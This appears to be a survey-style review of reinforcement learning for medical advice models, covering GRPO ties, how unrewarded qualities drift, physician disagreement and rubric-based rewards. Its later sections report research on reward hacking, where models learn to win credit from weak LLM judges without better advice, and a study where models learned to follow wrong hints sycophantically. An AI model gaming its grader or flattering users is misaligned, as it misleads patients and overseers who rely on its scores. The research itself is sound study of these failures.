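Suppose the pregnant woman with the urinary infection asks the model herself what she should take, and a verifier checks only the drug's name. All eight rollouts recommend nitrofurantoin. One explains why the drug suits this stage of pregnancy, asks about allergies and tells her to get help quickly if she develops a fever or back pain. Another gives only the name and dose. A third gives a false reason. All eight earn a reward of 1, so the group's average is 1 and every advantage is zero.

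According to *ExTra* (2026), only the penalty for drifting from a reference model, if the developer uses one, can still change the model when a group is tied like this. The penalty pulls the explanations back towards the reference model's, whether those are good or bad.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that such ties occur at rates of 28% to 45% in mathematics training across models of five sizes. Their remedy adds invented rewards to a tied group when the software calculates the average and standard deviation. With eight rewards of 1 and one invented reward of 0.5, each real answer gets an advantage of about +0.35. This restores a training signal, and it raised accuracy in mathematics by 4 to 6 points. It would not help in the pregnant woman's case, because the careful explanation and the false one would both get +0.35.

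Other developers discard tied groups. For tasks with reference answers, *KMed-31B Technical Report* describes leaving them out and sampling new questions instead. This makes sense if the aim is more correct answers, but it also removes questions that the model always gets right, where only the explanation is left to improve.

A finer reward produces fewer ties but doesn't eliminate them. In *ConRub-Med*, which scores answers against a checklist, 2.8% of groups of answers were tied in the first pass through the data and 7.7% in the third. By the third pass, every answer had full marks in most of the tied groups.

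### How an unrewarded quality changes

A group with both right and wrong answers produces a signal that also reaches the explanations, because every token in a correct answer gets the same positive advantage. Whether the explanations get better or worse depends on how their quality correlates with correctness.

Take one question. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$, $r(y)$ its reward, and $c(y)$ some other quality, such as 1 for a good explanation and 0 for a poor one. Write $\bar r$ and $\bar c$ for the averages over the model's answers. Suppose a small training step of size $h$ makes answers with above-average rewards more likely:

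$$\pi'(y) = \pi(y)\,[1 + h\,(r(y) - \bar r)]$$

The new probabilities still add up to 1, because the deviations from the average cancel out. The new average of $c$ is

$$\sum_y \pi'(y)\,c(y) = \bar c + h \sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)\,c(y) = \bar c + h\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, c)$$

So the unrewarded quality changes by $h$ times its covariance with the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the size of the step but not its direction.

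In an invented example, half the answers are correct, and 30% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones explain the treatment well. Overall, 40% of answers explain it well, and 15% are both correct and well explained. The covariance between correctness and good explanation is therefore 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.05. A training step of size 0.1 raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 52.5% and lowers the share of good explanations from 40% to 39.5%. If training continues until every answer is correct, and 30% of correct answers still explain the treatment well, the share of good explanations falls to 30%. It stays there because all the answers in each group then get the same reward.

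With the two percentages swapped, the covariance is +0.05 and explanations improve even though they aren't rewarded. So the argument doesn't imply that counselling must suffer. Some parts of it probably benefit. A model that considers fetal safety will choose the right drug more often and is also more likely to mention it to the patient. It is harder to see why a model that asks what the patient is worried about would name the right drug more often. A model that uses much of its response to compare antibiotics may also have less room to address the patient's concerns.

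The derivation treats each answer's probability as if it could change by itself, but a real update changes parameters that all answers share. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive an exact version by replacing the bracket in the first formula with the actual ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. The result is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

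They tested it by training a small, half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and only a correct answer earned a reward. When the hints were right at least half the time, some of the models learned to follow them. One of three training runs at 50% produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint, as did two of three at 75% and two of three at 90%. No model learned to do this when the hints were right 25% of the time or less. A model trained without hints reached 99% accuracy on the same arithmetic, so the task could be solved without them. The covariance formula matched the measured change to within 0.016.

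This is a toy setting, but a similar problem could arise in medicine. Patients often arrive with their own idea of what is wrong. If that idea is usually right in the training cases, rewarding the correct diagnosis could also teach the model to agree with the patient.

In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 patterns of activity inside a larger model as it trained on school mathematics. Patterns that initially correlated with correct answers generally strengthened, and those that initially correlated with wrong answers generally weakened. Most of this change happened within about five training steps, although accuracy kept improving. Because the covariance changes during training, the formula accounts for each step but can't be used to forecast a whole run.

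One suggestion is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the model shows an unwanted trait. This is feasible for sycophancy on arithmetic, but to penalise poor counselling, the developer would first need a way to score it.

### More than one right answer

Writing an answer key for counselling is difficult because good advice depends on the patient. Suppose two 68-year-olds with equally worn knees ask whether to have a replacement. One wants to go back to hill walking and has family to help with the recovery. The other looks after a disabled husband and can't spend weeks recovering. An operation may be right for the first but wrong for the second, and for many patients both operating and waiting are reasonable. If the key accepted only one of these options, a good doctor who recommended the other would score zero.

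Murphy and Saenz (2026) built the simulated clinical tasks in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* so that a program could score them exactly. They accept that communication, shared decisions and trade-offs that depend on preferences may still need human judgement.

HealthBench gives some idea of how consistent that judgement is. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians about whether a reply met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged the same reply against the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of decisions were "met", two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, so the observed 77.5% agreement is not far above chance. OpenAI's own analysis found lower agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, probably because its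 measure gives equal weight to the rarer "not met" decisions. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

If one physician's decisions were used as the answer key, a second physician would therefore reject more than a fifth of them. If disagreements were independent, two physicians marking a reply on ten criteria would give identical marks only 8% of the time. Physicians agreed almost completely about clearly good replies and disagreed most about borderline ones. This makes training with GRPO harder, because it has to rank several attempts by the same model at the same question, and these are often of similar quality.

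It is tempting to put the disagreement down to questions on which medicine itself has no settled answer, but the data point elsewhere. Another group of physicians had labelled many of the conversations by type of uncertainty:

| Type of conversation | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

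Physicians can presumably agree that a reply should admit the evidence is unclear. They have more trouble agreeing when they don't know enough about the patient. This supports the view that advice depends on the patient's situation, and weakens the view that medicine is too uncertain to grade. It also suggests that adding more information about the patient to the test would reduce some of the disagreement. But the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is specific to the individual case. No physician judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas can't tell how much of the rest is inconsistency.

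The criteria also check only specific features of a reply, not whether there is one right answer. Two physicians who would advise the knee patient differently might both agree that a reply "explains the risks of surgery". A checklist can therefore accept several good answers, unlike an answer key.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with written criteria, found a similar pattern when two groups of physicians marked the same replies. Their agreement was substantial but uneven. The replies that were hard to mark were often plausible overall but left implicit something important to a person managing an illness at home, such as the follow-up plan or when to go to hospital.

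Clinicians also disagree about diagnoses. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75% of the time, and 48% for a borderline category. A diagnosis verifier hides such disagreement by using one label. That is often defensible because there is usually a fact about which disease a patient has, but there may be no comparable fact about the right answer for the two knee patients.

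### Developers collect the prompts they can score

Exams and hospital records provide questions that already have answers. For counselling, developers have to find the questions and then build a way to score the replies, so training sets contain fewer counselling questions than questions from exams and records.

The second stage of QuarkMed's reinforcement learning was meant to improve the model's general answers, yet about 60,000 of its 80,000 prompts were reasoning questions. The other 20,000 came from users' queries. Li and colleagues preferred prompts for which the model's attempts earned widely different scores. This avoids ties, but it also drops prompts on which the attempts differ only in ways the scoring doesn't detect.

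They built four kinds of learned reward for this stage:

- An honesty reward covered medical accuracy. One model, trained on examples that people had scored, wrote out its reasoning and graded the candidate answers. Its gradings and human labels then trained a faster reward model, and people relabelled the doubtful cases.
- For helpfulness, annotators compared answers to tens of thousands of user prompts. As the model found ways to inflate its score, for example by writing longer answers, annotators labelled new samples and the developers retrained the reward model.
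- A consistency reward checked that the final summary agreed with the reasoning before it.
- A compliance reward came from a model that graded answers against written rules on style and format.

Helpfulness comes closest to counselling. But the annotators judged which answer looked more useful, and they weren't the patients who would have to act on it.

Li and colleagues compared GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. They also included DeepSeek-R1 as a baseline:

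| Quality (maximum) | DeepSeek-R1 | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (5) | 3.60 | 3.49 | 3.84 |
| Honesty (3) | 2.24 | 2.16 | 2.40 |
| Harmlessness (3) | 2.76 | 2.72 | 2.88 |
| Logic (3) | 2.80 | 2.66 | 2.82 |
| Formatting (3) | 2.92 | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Relevance (3) | 2.94 | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| Comprehensiveness (3) | 2.60 | 2.72 | 2.56 |

Of the individual qualities, GRPO's largest lead over DeepSeek-R1 was in honesty, which had its own reward. It came last on comprehensiveness, which had no separate reward. This fits the idea that training improves what the reward measures, but the steps taken to limit inflated length could also have made the answers shorter and less comprehensive. The table has no scores from before GRPO training, so it can't show which qualities rose or fell.

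The QuarkMed paper also says that maximising verifiable reasoning "occasionally reduces stylistic empathy or brevity" unless the developer tunes for several goals at once. This would follow from the covariance argument if QuarkMed's warmer and shorter answers were less often correct. The paper gives no figures for this effect, so the claim remains an impression.

NAVER's KMed-31B had a similar imbalance. Its specialist models for exam questions and diagnosis had about 38,000 prompts with reference answers, all from public datasets. For consultations, the team wrote a simulator, generated the conversations, and had another model write a checklist for each. Reinforcement learning then used 10,000 of these prompts in one stage and 2,000 in the next. The simulated cases covered the 48 presentations and tasks in the Korean licensing exam's clinical skills objectives, except for breaking bad news.

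However, training on checkable tasks and open questions together doesn't always favour the checkable tasks, even when fewer of the prompts are open-ended. When NAVER trained one model on all the categories together, it kept about 90% of the consultation specialist's gain on HealthBench, while its score on the MedXpertQA exam fell about 3 points below the original model's. That run started from a model already fine-tuned on consultations, which probably helped.

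### Other explanations for the gap

QuarkMed's reward and its data both favoured structured tasks, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects outside medicine. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter base model with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts per run, and changed only the source of the prompts and the type of reward. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval, a chat test in which a judge model compares answers, with scores adjusted for length. The untrained model scored 4.3.

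| Prompts | Verifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 29.9 | 34.3 |
| Questions from many subjects | 35.1 | 47.8 |
| Open-ended chat | – | 61.2 |

These results give some support to the idea that better reasoning carries over to advice, since training only on mathematics raised the chat score by more than 25 points. Part of the gain probably comes from basic competence. A base model has not yet learned to give a finished reply, and coherent replies are more likely to be both correct and pleasant to read. In terms of the covariance argument, correctness and pleasantness rise together at first.

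But the transfer levelled off well below what direct training achieved. More checkable data didn't help either. A model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts scored 30.3. Both the reward and the prompts mattered. Switching to a reward model added 12.7 points on questions from many subjects but only 4.4 on mathematics, perhaps because there is little reason to prefer one correct solution to an equation over another.

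When Yin and colleagues trained a model on chat and then on mathematics with a verifier, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, but its score on a second chat test barely changed. Later training with verifiable rewards may therefore weaken a model's conversational ability, though the measured effect depends on the test.

Switching the judge to Gemini 3.8 Flash shrank the lead of chat training over the two verifier runs from 26–31 points to 11–13, but the ranking stayed the same. A reward model and a judge model may also share preferences that people don't have. Because the models were tested on chat rather than consultations, the result applies to medicine only by analogy.

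Base models still seem to have room to improve at counselling, at least on HealthBench, so a lack of room probably doesn't explain why reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards helps counselling less. Kimi-K2.6, the base model for *Cura 1T* (2026), scored 22.2 on HealthBench Hard and 50.3 on HealthBench Professional. Further training raised these scores to 36.8 and 66.2. *KMed-31B Technical Report* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 71.3 on MedXpertQA, the best exam score in its comparison, but at only 23.1 on HealthBench Hard. However, scores on the Hard subset exaggerate the room for improvement on everyday questions.

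*Cura 1T* also reports that its base model failed mainly by leaving out required points, and that the best of several attempts at a question scored little better than the average. If every attempt omits the same point, even a perfect reward for counselling cannot reinforce including it. The developers had to supply examples of the missing behaviour. Some of the gap between structured reasoning and counselling may therefore come from what models produce before training rather than from the reward.

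The benchmarks may miss real gains. HealthBench could overlook advice that is clearer or better suited to the patient, especially if it is shorter. The benchmarks may also show gains that aren't real. In the HealthBench experiments of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training against checklists made answers more complete but less correct, concise, relevant and safe.

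### What evidence would separate them

A medical version of Yin and colleagues' experiment would settle much of this. It would start from one model that can already hold a conversation, train it on equal numbers of structured and counselling prompts with different rewards, and have doctors and patients compare the answers from before and after without knowing which was which. The explanations predict different results:

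| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The reward ignores counselling | With the same prompts, a reward for the quality of advice improves it more than answer matching does |
| Too few counselling prompts | With the same reward, adding counselling prompts improves advice |
| Base models already counsel well | Even direct training on counselling produces little that people notice |
| Benchmarks miss the gains | After exam-only training, people prefer the new advice but benchmark scores don't rise |
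| Reasoning carries over | Exam-only training improves advice about as much as direct training |

More than one of these could be true. Yin and colleagues' results favour the first two, at least for general chat, and count against full transfer.

A cheaper test requires no training. A developer could sample several answers to each of a few hundred patients' questions that have a checkable part, such as which drug to take. A program would mark the choice of drug, and doctors and patients would rate the explanation without seeing the mark. The covariance between marks and ratings, calculated within each question, would show whether the first steps of RLVR are likely to improve the explanations or make them worse.

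## Can a doctor's checklist replace the answer key?

Good advice has no answer key, but a doctor can often list in advance what a good reply should contain. A rubric reward uses such a checklist in training, much as HealthBench uses one in testing. A judge model marks each weighted criterion as met or not met, and the points are combined into a score between 0 and 1.

### From checklist to reward

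Suppose a man who had a heart attack two years ago takes atorvastatin, a statin that lowers cholesterol. He writes that his thighs ache and asks whether he can stop taking it. A doctor might write these criteria, which are invented for this example:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains that the statin lowers his risk of another heart attack | +7 |
| Tells him to get urgent help if his urine turns dark or his muscles become very weak | +8 |
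| Says that a lower dose or a different statin might suit him | +6 |
| Asks about other causes, such as hard exercise or a new medicine | +4 |
| Tells him to stop for good without speaking to his doctor | −10 |

The reward is the reply's total as a share of the 25 positive points, with totals below zero counted as zero. Four rollouts might score as follows:

| Reply | Points | Reward | Advantage |
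|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all four positive criteria | 25 | 1.00 | +1.07 |
| Leaves out other causes | 21 | 0.84 | +0.65 |
| Explains the benefit and suggests another dose, but gives no warning | 13 | 0.52 | −0.18 |
| Gives the warning, but tells him to stop for good | −2 | 0 | −1.54 |

An answer key that accepted any reply advising him not to stop on his own would give the first three replies the same advantage, +0.58. The checklist scores them differently, so training discourages the reply that lacks a warning.

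Dividing by 25 doesn't affect GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any constant factor. The floor at zero does matter, because a reply that told him to stop and said nothing useful would total −10 but get the same zero as the reply that at least mentioned dark urine.

The checklist is also the same for everyone who sends this message. If the man would rather accept a higher risk than live with the aches, the reward reflects that only if the doctor added a criterion such as "asks how much the aches bother him".

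### *Rubrics as Rewards*

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe RLVR as the special case in which the checklist has one item, whether the answer matches the key. They had GPT-4o write criteria for 20,000 medical prompts, using a reference answer for each, and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. In one experiment, they used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and held back 1,000 for testing, which let them compare model-written criteria with the physicians' own:

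| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating, given a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written criteria, without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physicians' criteria | 34.8 |
| Model-written criteria, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a reference answer improved on the plain rating by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into criteria added another 4.2. Much of the benefit therefore comes from telling the judge what an expert would say. The physicians' criteria did no better than GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o based its criteria on answers that already contained expert knowledge.

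In the best version of the method, the judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall rating instead of adding up points. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights for the checklist items easier to interpret but harder to set well. A generic checklist used for every prompt also did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

Checklists and answer keys can also work together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites a study that used answer matching for closed questions and rubric rewards for open ones. The combination outperformed either reward alone.

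### ORBIT and Baichuan-M2

Wang and colleagues needed criteria for consultations that no physician had marked. Their method, ORBIT, searches the easier 4,000 HealthBench conversations for similar cases and criteria, which a language model uses as examples to write a checklist for each new consultation. ORBIT then drops consultations that the model being trained handles too well or too badly, and criteria that it already meets almost every time.

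Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 2,000 consultations produced the score of 27.5 on HealthBench Hard mentioned earlier. With 8,000 the score reached 33.6, and with 28,000 it reached 37.3. The gains were very uneven:

| Quality | Before | After 28,000 consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.8 | 48.9 |
| Context awareness | 0 | 31.3 |
| Accuracy | 24.1 | 38.1 |
| Instruction following | 45.0 | 49.1 |
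| Communication quality | 57.5 | 42.1 |

The model learned to include far more of what physicians look for. Its score on conversations where it needed more information from the user rose from 8.5 to 50.5. But its replies became harder to read, which matters in counselling.

The trained model also beat Baichuan-M2, a 32-billion-parameter Chinese medical model that scored 34.5 in the same comparison. Baichuan-M2's developers call its training system a "large verifier system". The score is for the finished model only, so it doesn't show how much that system added to the base model. The same is true of the *Medmarks* results for its successor, Baichuan M3.

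### Who writes the criteria, and at what cost

Criteria written by physicians for each case are the most expensive kind. HealthBench took 262 physicians 11 months. Each checklist also applies only to its own case, so one written about a patient's statin can't be used to grade advice about another patient's rash.

In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to make the physicians' work reusable. They grouped HealthBench criteria with similar meanings and, with expert review, reduced them to 29 general ones. For example, bans on inventing a laboratory result and on inventing a symptom became one ban on inventing clinical information. Two experts validated a tenth of the groupings, and the work took several weeks.

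This takes little work only because the 262 physicians had already written their criteria. In a field without such criteria, someone would have to write them first.

General criteria also have to fit the case. One of the 29 criteria is that the answer "should provide a combination therapy", which would be bad advice for many patients. Health-SCORE therefore has a model rate how relevant each criterion is to the prompt and keeps only those with high ratings, about 11 on average. On HealthBench's health-data tasks, such as writing up notes, Qwen3-8B scored 34.5 with this selection, 27.8 with a single instruction to follow the user's request, and 5.1 with all 29 criteria.

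Criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt resulted in a score of 32.1. Health-SCORE's 2.4-point advantage could be due to chance, because this part of HealthBench has only 477 conversations and the test used only some of them.

In Jin and colleagues' method, experts only define and validate standards for different qualities, situations and specialties. Language models then write the questions and criteria, and a reward model learns to score each quality separately. Their model, Shanzhi-M1, started from Qwen3-32B and scored 62.7 on HealthBench and 44.7 on its hard subset. They say the method cut expert labour by more than 90%, but they give no breakdown of the hours and were describing their own company's product.

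### Criteria that three models agree on

*ConRub-Med*, published in August 2026, needs no physician to write criteria. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a question. A fourth model removes errors and groups the proposals by meaning, and the method keeps only the points that all three models proposed. Requiring agreement is a reasonable way to filter out one model's odd proposals, but it can't catch a mistake that all three share, and it discards a good criterion that only one of them proposed.

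Two medical experts compared these checklists with ones written by a single model for the same 17 questions, without knowing which was which. Each expert rated 99.3% of the agreed criteria as clinically relevant, against 86.8% and 86.0% of the single model's. Nearly all the criteria in both groups were medically valid. The study shows that three models produced more relevant criteria than one, but it didn't include checklists written by physicians, so it doesn't show whether the models can replace a doctor.

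The agreed criteria also produced better training results. Qwen3-4B-Instruct started at 6.3 on HealthBench Hard and reached between 23.6 and 26.0 with one model's criteria and 32.7 with the agreed ones. An ordinary checklist gives the same zero for omitting a drug interaction as for making a false statement about it. The next version scored each criterion +1 if the reply covered it correctly, 0 if it was left out and −1 if the reply got it wrong, which raised the result to 36.4.

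The last change dealt with ties. When all eight rollouts get the same reward, the software divides them into four pairs, and a judge picks the better reply in each pair. It then judges each pair again with the replies in the opposite order, because models often favour whichever answer comes first. If the same reply wins both times, it gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. Otherwise both get zero.

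In one tied group, two replies to a radiation question got full marks on all seven criteria, including the correct dose rate of 2.14 units per hour. But one of them then multiplied the rate by 3,600 and gave 7,690. The judge missed the error when marking the criteria but noticed it when comparing the replies.

Of more than 15,000 groups, 847 were tied, and only 90 of those gained a training signal. Yet the HealthBench Hard score rose to 39.0, and the score on a test of instruction following, which had fallen from 87.3 to 44.4 during training, recovered to 74.7. It would be surprising if so few groups made that much difference. Each version was trained only once, so some of the recovery may be luck.

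### Credit for things the reply doesn't contain

Even a good criterion works only if the judge applies it correctly. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The checklist requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The reply only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it the points anyway.

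To see how common this is, they took 1,000 rollouts in which the judge had marked a criterion as met. They then had GPT-5.5 delete the content that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In the statin example, a vague remark that muscle pain can be serious might earn the 8 points for the urgent warning.

Their remedy has the judge score each criterion on whether the reply satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three scores counts. Between training stages, the method also rewrites vague criteria and gives more weight to the kinds that the model keeps failing. It revised 45% of the HealthBench criteria at least once, even though physicians had written them.

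On the accuracy part of HealthBench Hard, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary GRPO with a checklist and 13.0 with MetaRubric. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 13.3, so changing the algorithm helped about as much. MetaRubric beat Dr. GRPO with the two other models tested, but by less than a point each time.

### A model that grades its own answers

Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* that letting a model mark its own work during training worked well, even though judges often make mistakes. They trained Qwen3-32B on the 4,000 easier HealthBench conversations, using the physicians' criteria, and tested it on the hard 1,000. Its score rose from 14.7 to 44.6 with a fixed copy of Qwen3-32B as the judge, and to 50.0 when the model being trained did the marking. OpenAI's o3 scored 32 and GPT-5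 scored 46.2.

GPT-4.1 gave the final scores, so the model's test results weren't simply due to lenient self-grading. The physicians had already decided what a reply should mention, and checking whether it mentions dark urine is much easier than knowing that it should. Self-grading also halved the number of processors, because no separate judge had to run.

By contrast, training the model to imitate the ideal replies that come with HealthBench lowered its score on the hard subset from 19.9 to almost zero. Another model graded the replies, and extended reasoning was switched off. Imitation was also the weakest method in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison.

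### Better advice or the style of the test?

Ye and colleagues trained on conversations from the same benchmark as their test, with criteria from the same group of physicians. The model could have learned what these physicians tend to reward, as a student learns an examiner's habits. A comparison with models trained on other material gives some idea of how much this matters. The table shows scores on HealthBench Hard:

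| Starting model and training | Source of the criteria | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ORBIT (Wang and colleagues) | A model, using HealthBench examples | 7.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, *ConRub-Med* | Three models that agree | 6.3 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, *ConRub-Med* | Three models that agree | 9.5 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, Shanzhi-M1 (Jin and colleagues) | Models, under experts' standards | about 24 | 44.7 |
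| Qwen3-32B, fixed judge (Ye and colleagues) | HealthBench physicians | 14.7 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, self-grading (Ye and colleagues) | HealthBench physicians | 14.7 | 50.0 |

Shanzhi-M1's starting score is an estimate that assumes its reported 85% improvement is a relative gain. The three starting scores for Qwen3-32B differ by up to 15 points, so small differences in this table mean little.

Neither ConRub-Med nor Shanzhi-M1 trained on HealthBench conversations, yet both made large gains. With the smaller Qwen model, ConRub-Med did slightly better than ORBIT, even though ORBIT had HealthBench criteria to copy from. Familiarity with HealthBench therefore can't explain most of the improvement, though it may explain some of self-grading's lead over the other 32-billion-parameter models.

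A broader effect of style is harder to rule out, because any checklist rewards a reply for covering many points, and a model can learn to do that without learning any medicine. ConRub-Med's smaller model mostly learned to use the medical knowledge it already had. Despite its large gain on HealthBench Hard, it improved by less than 2 points on two medical exams, MedXpertQA and MedMCQA, and its PubMedQA score fell by almost 5 points.

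Yang and colleagues found something similar without any training. When they put the relevant Health-SCORE criteria in GPT-5's prompt, its context-awareness score on the health-data tasks rose from 22.5 to 49.7, while its accuracy rose only from 64.4 to 68.6. GPT-5 could evidently do much of what the physicians wanted but didn't do it unless prompted to.

The gain is still useful, because a patient is better off with a model that gives the warning about dark urine unprompted than with one that could give it but leaves it out. Some of the benefit also carries over to a test written by different people. On CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark that focuses on safety and effectiveness, models trained with Health-SCORE did better than those trained with the simpler rewards. Their replies were also shorter than the original model's, averaging 364 tokens instead of 683, perhaps because one of the 29 criteria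 penalises long answers.

### Adding unlike qualities together

Even with better criteria, a checklist can still give an accurate but curt reply the same total as a friendly but vague one. GRPO then treats the two replies as equally good.

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, analyse what happens to the spread of rewards. Suppose the scores for different qualities, such as accuracy and communication, each have variance $\sigma^2$, and no two of them have a correlation above $\rho$. If quality $m$ has a share $\beta_m$ of the total weight, the variance of the combined reward $R$ satisfies

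$$\mathrm{Var}(R) \le \sigma^2\left(\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_m \beta_m^2\right)$$

With five equally weighted qualities and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the combined reward has at most 60% of the variance of each separate score, because high marks for one quality partly cancel low marks for another. In 16 rollouts per prompt from Qwen3-4B, the combined reward had a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate qualities.

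They argue that the smaller spread weakens the training signal. But a uniformly narrower spread doesn't affect GRPO, just as dividing by 25 had no effect in the statin example. The more serious problem is that the total doesn't show which quality made one reply better than another.

The ARL-RR method divides the criteria into accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality, and rewards only one of these during each pass through the data before moving to the next. Qwen3-4B scored 0.690 on held-out HealthBench conversations when trained on the combined reward, and 0.716 when trained with ARL-RR. For models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the gains were 0.020, 0.011 and 0.026. Qwen3-32B was the main judge, so these scores aren't comparable with scores given by GPT-4.1.

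Alternating between qualities avoids having to weight accuracy against communication, but the order of the stages affects the result. Lan and colleagues therefore tried each quality on a sample of the data before every stage and trained on the one that gave the best score. With a 30% sample, Qwen3-4B scored 0.746, compared with an average of 0.712 for random orders, and training took about 30% longer. Over 15 stages, they trained on each of the five qualities exactly three times, so the improvement came from the order rather than extra training on any one quality.

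## Does a higher checklist score mean better advice?

A model trained on checklists can raise its score by giving better advice or by learning what the judge gives points for. In May 2026, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tried to distinguish the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts, using machine-written checklists from the RubricHub collection. One run used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model, as the judge, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the answers against the same checklists. These reference judges took no part in training, so the model could not adapt to them.

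On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge gave credit that most of the reference judges refused on 10.3% of the criteria. The figure for the strong judge was 4.8%. To see how these errors grew, Mahmoud and colleagues compared versions of the model 25 training steps apart and calculated an exploitation rate:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{newly credited points that all three reference judges reject}}{\text{all newly credited points}}$$

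During training with the weak judge, the judge awarded points for criteria that the model had failed 25 steps earlier. The share of these points rejected by all three reference judges rose from about 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Under the weak judge, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise as the 7-billion-parameter model.

Some of the rise may come from errors in the scoring. A judge makes random mistakes at every step, so when real improvement slows, mistakes account for a larger share of the new gains in score. But random mistakes can't explain why the weak judge's scores kept climbing after the reference judges' scores had levelled off. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, consistent biases and random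 noise. Noise tends to average out because it favours a different answer each time, whereas a bias, such as scoring long answers higher, pushes the model in the same direction at every step.

HealthBench provides a separate check, in which GPT-4.1 marks the answers to 1,000 conversations. The untrained model scored 21.4. The weak-judge model peaked at 29.3 after 200 steps and fell to 27.7 by step 450. The paper puts this loss at a quarter of the model's gain, though these scores give about a fifth. The strong-judge model peaked at 31.9 and finished at 31.6. Both models ended well above where they started, and the weak judge's main effect was that training after step 200 brought no further improvement.

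Later studies found a similar pattern with newer models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the model's HealthBench Hard answers every 20 steps. Claude's score for the answers peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72. Fan and Yoon trained the same model on HealthBench conversations with the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The reward from that judge also rose, while the scores from three stronger judges fell.

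### How judges give credit by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to classify 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their medical runs and two similar runs on science questions. They found three kinds of error, illustrated here with invented replies to the man whose thighs ache on a statin:

- **Part of a compound criterion (36% of cases).** The reply should name both dark urine and severe weakness as reasons to get urgent help. It names only weakness, and the judge gives full credit.
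- **Something implied counts as said (35%).** The reply should tell him not to stop the tablets before speaking to his doctor. It says only that doctors can review a prescription, and the judge infers the rest.
- **A related topic counts as the precise claim (29%).** The reply should explain that the statin lowers his risk of another heart attack. It says that statins lower cholesterol.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A better judge therefore seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds. In the statin example, each error rewards a reply that leaves out something the man needs to know.

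### Judges with and without the checklist

Even a perfectly marked checklist can omit things that matter. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference judges compare the strong-judge medical model's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the checklist, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

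The judges without the checklist also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The table shows their average ratings on the study's own prompts and on HealthBench:

| Quality | Own prompts, before | After | HealthBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
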